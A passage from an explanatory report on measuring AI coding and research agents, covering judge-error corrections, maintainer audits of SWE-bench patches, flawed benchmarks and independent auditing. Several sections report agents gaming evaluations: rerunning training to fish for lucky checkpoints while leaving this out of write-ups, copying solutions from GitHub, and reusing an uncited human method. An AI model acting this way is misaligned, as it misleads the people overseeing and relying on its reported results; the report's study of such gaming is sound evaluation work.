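| 0.50 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

PPI++ does best in every row, but the grader's accuracy limits the gain. With unlimited grading, 100 hand labels would be worth about 250 if the grader's specificity were 0.80, but only about 130 if it were 0.50.

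Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on their Claude Opus 4 data, using hand labels for 10% of the comparisons and repeating the random split 1,000 times. In some settings, intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. But the ordinary formula for 41 to 49 hand labels, with no judge, gives a width of about 23 to 26 points, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

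### When PPI++ does worse than hand labels

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ intervals are guaranteed to improve on those from hand labels alone only in large samples, although Angelopoulos and colleagues say they always do. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the hand labels, and with few labels a poor estimate can add more noise than the grader removes.

Mani and colleagues find that when data follow a bell curve and grading is unlimited, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between verdicts and true labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is now the number of hand labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Pass/fail data don't follow the rule exactly, but it is a useful guide. The two invented graders, with correlations of about 0.77 and 0.50, are well above the threshold. For the comparisons with Qwen3-235B in Chen and colleagues' data,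 GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had a correlation of about 0.14 with people's, just below what would be a threshold of about 0.15.

An evaluator can't reliably check whether the grader is good enough using the same few labels, since that check is just as noisy. They need outside evidence, such as results from a similar project. Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend choosing λ on half of the labels and calculating the estimate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This raises the required correlation somewhat, to about 0.35 with 20 labels.

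Another way to cope with scarce labels is to accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that is plausible given the hand labels. Because a judge is seldom equally reliable on all answers, a second version groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. That version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which makes the typical error up to about 16% smaller. It still needs hand labels for the model under evaluation.

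### Reusing hand labels from another model

Labelling another 100 repairs by hand for every new version of the agent is expensive, so the company would like to reuse the old labels. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is the right method for this, despite its larger variance. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the model under test succeeds 50% of the time. PPI's estimate averages 40% if the hand labels come from a set where 25% of answers are right, and 60% if they come from a set where 75% are right. Rogan–Gladen gives about 50% in both cases, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

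The values of λ show why. When both samples come from the same agent and population, a gap between the grader's two pass rates is mostly due to chance, so PPI++ correctly discounts it. When the samples come from agents with different success rates, the gap reflects a real difference that the grader's mistakes have shrunk to J times its true size, so dividing the gap by J recovers that difference.

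This correction works only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, so that its mistakes depend on whether a repair is good and not on which agent wrote it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style could break this assumption, and suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long answers.

The grader passed the invented company's new agent on 82 of the 100 bugs, compared with 72 for the old one. If the grader has a specificity of 0.80 for both agents, their true success rates are 83% and 69%, a gain of 13 points. But if the grader passes half of the new agent's bad repairs, that agent's true rate is 71%, and the gain is only about 2 points.

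Fiedler gives a general formula for the resulting error in the new model's estimate:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

Each change is the new model's value minus the old model's, θ is the new model's true success rate, and J is the grader's value for the old model. When J is low, even small changes cause large errors.

In Fiedler's simulations, two models differed by 5 points in true accuracy, and the judge graded one more accurately than the other. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the Rogan–Gladen comparison with shared labels was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model had close to its stated coverage throughout. The simulations held the judge's error rates constant within each model, which may favor the corrections more than real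 data would.

### A correction that reversed the result

Fiedler then tried the methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each small model's reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing that model's final choice. Fiedler used the answer key in place of hand labels on a random third of the questions.

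In biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 71.8%, so Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points. The table gives each method's estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
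| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same total number of labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with labels for Qwen 2.5 alone made the error much larger. Most of the error came from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Reusing Qwen 2.5's error rates therefore gave Gemma 3 an estimated accuracy of 24%.

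With labels for both models, Rogan–Gladen was no longer wrong with high confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four intervals use the same split of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one independent miss than to three.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may also reflect how Fiedler set up the task. A model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning. A judge that rejects the reasoning has done what the prompt asked, but its verdict counts as a mistake under the answer key. If Gemma 3 reached the right letter through poor reasoning more often than Qwen 2.5 did, that would lower the judges' measured sensitivity for Gemma 3.

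### Checking whether labels can be shared

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each of the two models and the difference between them, ΔJ, with intervals for every estimate. In biology, both measures showed clear warning signs. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero.

Sharing labels can be unsafe even when these checks give good results. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, J was moderate, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet Rogan–Gladen with shared labels estimated that Gemma 3 was behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ estimated a gap of about one point.

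ΔJ can also hide a change that matters, because a fall in specificity and a rise in sensitivity partly cancel. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 (0.64) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.80). Its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma 3, so the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction then put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2. An evaluator should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

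Two wrong estimates can also produce an accurate comparison by luck. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The estimated difference was almost exactly right, but both success rates were about 39 percentage points too high.

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler agree about the mathematics but differ on how safely an evaluator can assume that a judge has the same error rates on different models. The assumption is especially doubtful for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because training changes the kinds of bad answers the policy gives. Testing it requires hand labels for the new policy, and once the company has enough of those, it can use them in PPI++ and no longer needs the old ones. Reusing old labels could still save money over a long series of similar versions, if the company occasionally labels a fresh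 sample to check that the error rates haven't changed.

### Correcting simulated robot trials with real ones

A simulator can serve as an imperfect grader for a robot. It runs thousands of trials without anyone resetting the scene by hand, but its results can differ from those of the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. They run a small number of trials both on the real robot and in a simulated copy of the same scene. To correct the simulator's bias, they add the average difference between the paired results (real minus simulated) to the average of all the simulated trials. This is essentially PPI, with real trials in place of hand labels.

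Researchers who had trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 for failing to grasp the object to 1 for completing the task, with partial credit in between.

With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an interval this narrow without the simulator. For a second policy, a general-purpose model called π0, it needed over 20% fewer. Adding more simulations soon stopped helping, because the small number of paired trials limited how precisely the simulator's bias could be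 measured.

The method's guarantee assumes that the paired objects and the simulation-only objects come from the same population. Here the simulation-only objects came from an existing library of 3D models. The researchers removed those with no counterpart among the real objects, but the two collections may still differ in ways that affect the robot. If they do, the correction measured on the paired objects may be wrong for the simulation-only ones. Similarly, a grader's error rates may not carry over from one agent to another.

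How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts individual real results. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for π0 when objects started from any of four positions. Without the fourth position, π0's correlation fell to about −0.05, and no version of SureSim beat using the real trials alone. The simulator had correctly predicted that the fourth position would be harder for π0, but not which objects it would struggle with in the other three. A few dozen paired trials would reveal such a weak correlation before anyone spent time building thousands of simulated scenes.

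## Auditing outcomes against the standard that matters

A success rate corrected for grader error depends on the question the human labellers answered. If the invented company asked them only whether each repair stops the reported bug, its corrected rate of 69% estimates how often the agent's repairs do that. The code's maintainers may still reject a working repair because it duplicates an existing function, slows down another part of the program or is too complicated to maintain.

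An outcome audit measures this difference by asking people who know the work whether they would accept a sample of the results.

### Designing the audit

Before any reviewer sees the agent's work, the company writes down what counts as acceptable, including how to treat repairs that need only a small correction. "Would you merge this change as it stands?" is a good question for reviewers because maintainers answer it every day. "Is this a good repair?" is a worse one because each reviewer has to pick their own standard.

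It then draws repairs at random from those that passed the independent grader and, separately, from those that failed. Auditing only the passes can lower the success rate but not raise it, and the reverse is true of auditing only the failures. Reviewers should spend most of their time on passes if most repairs passed and they are unlikely to accept many failures. The invented company should review about four or five passes for each failure.

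Reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an agent wrote a repair, or what the grader thought of it. The company can put all the repairs into the same format and delete leftover debugging files. Reviewers may still recognize an agent's style, so it is worth asking them afterwards to guess who wrote each repair. If they do much better than chance, the audit wasn't really blind.

Some of the repairs should be human ones that maintainers have already accepted. If reviewers reject many of these, they are stricter than the original maintainers or inconsistent. A few repairs with known faults help to catch reviewers who approve everything. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used a similar check on language models' verdicts about coding tasks. Two of its authors judged items without seeing the verdicts, including 30 in which the models had found no problem. One objected to three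 of the 30 and the other to one. They also reviewed 15 patches (code changes) that the models had called wrong even though they passed the tests. One agreed with the models on 10 of these and the other on 12.

More than one person should review the work, because experts often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers should therefore judge the work separately, and the company should set a tie-breaking rule beforehand.

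Finally, reviewers record the main reason for each rejection. They reject both a repair that doesn't fix the bug and one that ignores the project's naming conventions, but better instructions to the agent may be enough to solve the second problem.

### What maintainers accepted

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, published in March 2026, followed much of this procedure. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR placed each pull request in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. METR did not tell them who had written the code.

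The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, but accepted only about 68%. On average, they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about final details.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

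Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the attempts. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the models' passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

The adjustment is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the baseline. The Wilson interval for the 68% baseline, which is based on 47 fixes, runs from 54% to 80%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 63% with a baseline of 54%, and to 43% with a baseline of 80%. The baseline could also be too high, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects.

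The gap also varied between projects.

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer. METR calculated its standard errors by resampling individual patches, so they don't measure how much the result would change with other projects or maintainers.

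In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for this made little difference. But METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample of failures would be.

Perfectionism among maintainers doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were still about half the test scores.

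The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The later step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. A developer who saw only the test scores would miss these changes in why patches were rejected.

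The gap may partly reflect the agents' set-up. They had no chance to revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The study covers one benchmark, one software set-up and models released up to late 2025, so today's agents may do better. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), and it shrank to 4.1 (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

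### Working through the invented audit

The invented company's independent grader passed 72 of 100 repairs. Suppose maintainers review a random 40 of the 72 and accept 26, or 65%. If none of the 28 failed repairs is acceptable, the audited success rate is

0.72 × 0.65 = 0.468

or about 47%. Both factors come from samples, so both contribute to the standard error. With pass rate p from n bugs and acceptance rate a from m reviewed passes,

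SE² ≈ a² · p(1 − p)/n + p² · a(1 − a)/m

The first term is 0.00085 and the second is 0.00295. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 35% to 59%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the audit, so extra reviews reduce the error more than extra bugs do. The figures in the table depend on the two rates staying the same.

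| Bugs graded | Passes reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | all 72 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 160 | 2.9 points |

Reviewing another 32 repairs reduces the error more than collecting and grading another 900 bugs. A company may therefore spend months building a large automatic evaluation and still have a less accurate estimate because it is missing a few days of reviews.

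Maintainers can easily test the assumption about failed repairs by also reviewing ten of the 28 failures. If they accept one, the estimate rises by 0.28 × 0.10, or 2.8 points, to about 50%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If they accept none, up to 26% of failures could still be acceptable, at 95% confidence, which would add as much as 7 points to the success rate.

These standard errors do not account for differences between reviewers. Suppose maintainers' acceptance rates for the same repairs have a standard deviation of 10 points. An audit by one maintainer then has an additional error of 0.72 × 10, or about 7 points, and more reviews by the same person won't reduce it. Dividing the work equally among four maintainers reduces it to 3.6 points.

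The company must also decide whether to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, as METR did. Suppose it mixes in 20 previously merged human repairs and the maintainers accept 16, or 80%. The adjusted success rate is 0.468/0.80, or 58.5%, but its standard error is about 10 points because the baseline comes from only 20 repairs. The unadjusted 47% estimates how often maintainers would merge the agent's first attempt. The adjusted figure compares the agent with human developers whose finished work the same maintainers reviewed. A buyer will usually care more about the 47%, and can judge the maintainers' strictness from how many of the 20 human repairs they accepted.

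### Auditing the tests

When maintainers reject a repair that passed the tests, the fault may lie in the test suite. SWE-bench Verified's creators had three people review each task, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI. But *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this early screening checked only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch.

A later check by Epoch AI had a similar gap. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions solved. They inspected 40 of these, judged 14 invalid, and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. They acknowledged that passing patches could contain bugs that the tests missed, but their estimate couldn't include such cases because they inspected only tasks the models had failed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark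 "Flawed".

A patch can pass because the tests don't cover the part it gets wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, which crashed when a user created a two-dimensional point under a certain setting. An agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests, but unlike the original human fix, it no longer raised the proper error when a coordinate was a complex number.

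In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors systematically. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

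Stronger tests can also be unfair if they depend on details of the original fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation, found this problem in the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* guarded against this automatically by keeping a new test only if the original fix and every patch not labelled wrong passed it.

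Audits of this kind report different quantities that are easy to confuse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Shreshth Rajan which found that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks accept an incorrect patch. *RoboBugBench* cites another study that put the figure at 77%. Both count tasks where someone found at least one wrong patch that passes, so the figure tends to rise as researchers look harder. Neither figure is the share of an agent's passing patches that are wrong, because an agent could still write a correct patch for a task with weak tests.

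OpenAI reviewed two coding benchmarks and stopped recommending both. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks on which models had given inconsistent results, so the share of bad tasks among them can't be applied to the other 362. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured software development ability, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

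OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reported problems with SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

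The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed over, so the totals exclude any faults it missed. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have given an estimate of how many faults were missed.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best models score 80.3%, so they must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. A model might also have memorised the original solution or looked it up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the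 researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Better tests would probably close only part of the gap that METR found. Yu and colleagues' tests rejected about 20% of passing patches, while METR's maintainers rejected about 60%. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies covered different agents and METR's maintainers were strict with human work too. But the maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, which tests seldom measure.

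The invented company can turn each rejected repair that passed the grader into a new test, and it should add those tests to the next evaluation. If it also uses them to rescore the current 100 repairs, it should report that result separately from the original 72.

### Research that needs expert judgement

There is no test suite for an AI-written research paper. Even if the paper comes with working code and a table of improvements, a reader still has to judge whether the experiments support the claims and whether the idea is new.

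*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a method for training language models. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced this method.

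On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. That fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for its method making training much slower and excluded gains that came from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement, although its write-up reported one.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. This is the winner's curse again, but caused by the agent instead of the developer. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The researchers could see this because they had the transcripts as well as the finished reports.

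They also had to check for originality, because the score did not show whether a model had invented its method. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored highest by partly reimplementing the human method without citing it. That method was probably in its training data.

Kirgis and colleagues used a procedure they call *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, computing for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The agents could not find the answers online because the papers weren't public. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

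Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers objected to small or artificial datasets, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unclear writing. Both papers would probably have passed an evaluation that checked only whether the code ran and the results could be reproduced.

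The agents' own reviewing tools were more lenient than the experts but still somewhat useful. The self-reviews never recommended acceptance, though they usually gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. They raised many of the same objections as the experts but listed serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

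The audit had no good papers for comparison, so Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the AI self-reviews recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. The human grades have the same problem, at least in principle, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Mixing in human papers on similar questions would have helped, although few people would be qualified to grade them.

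Two questions are also far too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so a fault in one model or its software is a less likely explanation. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. They published the reviews and most of the other material so that others could check their judgement.

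Scores from expert grading can also be easy to misread. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and applied the standards they expect of people. The best models satisfied 65% of the rubric on average. That score doesn't mean 65% of the work was ready to use, because a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still need rewriting.

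### What happens after acceptance

Reviewers can make mistakes, and some faults appear only when people use the software. A company can therefore track repairs after accepting them and record whether anyone reverses them, reports the bug again or has to fix something the repair broke. These later outcomes depend less on how convincing the code looked in review, but each captures only some kinds of failure.

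*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered developers to double their output using AI. As output grew, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The paper concludes that there was no sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

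Part of the difficulty is that the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that developers merged stayed fairly steady. At such a company, a merge is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be, so an audit needs reviewers who read the code.

Growth in the number of merged changes can also make the reversal rate look too low. Suppose developers merge 100 changes in January and 200 in March, and in March they reverse five of the January changes. Dividing the five by March's total gives 2.5%, but the correct rate for January's changes is at least 5%. He and colleagues warn of this dilution and note that counting reversals and quick fixes misses undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Someone may also leave a bad change in place because other code has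 come to depend on it, or repair it months later without linking the repair to the original change.

The invented company can avoid the dilution by following a fixed group of repairs for a set time, such as 90 days, and comparing them with human repairs merged into the same projects in the same period. The results will cover only repairs that maintainers accepted, since rejected ones never reach users. They will also be imprecise at first. If the company merges the 26 accepted repairs and none causes a known problem within 90 days, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

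## Who should do the audit, and what makes it independent

In the hypothetical audit, maintainers accepted 26 of 40 repairs, which put the agent's success rate at 47%. A buyer will want to know who chose the 40 repairs, who paid the maintainers, which records they saw, and whether the developer would have published a worse result. If the developer controls any of these, the published figure can be too high even when every reviewer is honest.

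### Four decisions the developer should give up

At a 65% acceptance rate, about 47 of the 72 repairs that passed the grader are acceptable. If the company picks the cases and can recognise good work, it could send the maintainers 40 acceptable repairs and report a success rate of 72%. To prevent this, the company can give the auditor a complete numbered list of attempts, including the failures, before the auditor draws a random sample. If the auditor also collects the bug reports, the company can't pick easy ones.

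A company that pays for its own audit can influence the result mainly because it chooses the auditor. Suppose auditors differ in strictness, and their estimates for the same agent have a standard deviation of 7 points. A company that hires three of them and publishes the most favourable report will overstate its success rate by about 6 points on average. Auditors who hope for repeat business also have a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may own shares in the company or later take a job there. One solution is for developers or buyers to pay into a common fund, and for a third party to assign the auditor at a fee fixed in advance.

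The auditor needs the raw records because finished work doesn't show how the company obtained it. Epoch AI learned of its agents' selective reruns from the transcripts. The agent in the earlier example repairs 24% of bugs only half the time. It succeeds on 72% of all bugs with one attempt at each, but on 78% if the company makes two attempts at each bug and submits the better one. The auditor should therefore run the agent or read the complete, time-stamped logs, and can compare the number of attempts with the computing bill.

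A company with a veto over publication can hide bad results. Suppose many companies commission honest audits of agents that succeed 47% of the time, each with a standard error of 6.2 points, and publish only the results above 47%. The published figures will average 52%. The contract should let the auditor publish any result after a fixed period, such as 30 days, in which the company can correct factual errors and ask to remove trade secrets. The auditor should be free to say that material was removed and how much it matters. If the auditor also announces the audit when it begins, outsiders will notice if no report appears.

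### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants traditionally hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

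- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these *backchecks* took place within about ten days.
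- In the second year, an auditor's fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the backchecks.

Backchecks at plants under the old rules showed that the existing audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

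Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than was found in the backchecks. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so a better choice of auditors can't explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back.

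Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests this change had its own effect. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

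An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest, but the effect may differ in size. In Gujarat, the low fees suggest that auditors often skipped measurements. The backchecks there also repeated a physical measurement by the same method, so a consistent discrepancy was good evidence of false reporting, whereas two maintainers can honestly disagree about a repair. Backchecking a fifth of the hypothetical audit would provide only eight second opinions, enough to expose only an extremely lenient reviewer. An organisation that oversees many audits could pool each auditor's backchecks across them.

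Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and a regulator that could disconnect a plant's electricity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can rigorously assess the most capable AI models, and assigning auditors at random does little when there are only two or three to choose from.

### Reviewers who know whose work they are judging

A reviewer with no financial tie to the company may still hope for a particular result. Medical researchers have measured the effect of such hopes by comparing blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment a patient received, with assessors who do.

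Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they calculated an *odds ratio* from each kind of assessor's judgements. This is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure in the comparison group, so a lower ratio favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' ratio was 0.64 times that of the blinded assessors, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96.

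Suppose maintainers are comparing two coding agents and would accept half of each agent's repairs if they didn't know which agent made them. With a bias of this size towards one agent, they would accept 61% of its repairs and 50% of the other's.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out such a bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates of the treatment effect. The disagreements biased the estimates because they mostly favoured the new treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who received it, but only 18% fewer in the comparison groups.

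The results varied widely, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Most of the outcomes also required personal judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect in studies that analysed subjective and objective outcomes together. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider evidence on blinding as inconsistent.

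Blinding is worthwhile when an audit requires judgement, such as deciding whether to merge a repair, which is why METR hid the authorship of its patches. It should matter less when the auditor only counts server crashes. The direction of the bias is harder to predict for AI than in medicine. Doctors testing a treatment often hope that it works, but a maintainer may be either enthusiastic about AI-written code or tired of it. Hiring the maintainer through an independent body does not remove either attitude.

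### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. They reported an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's figures. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

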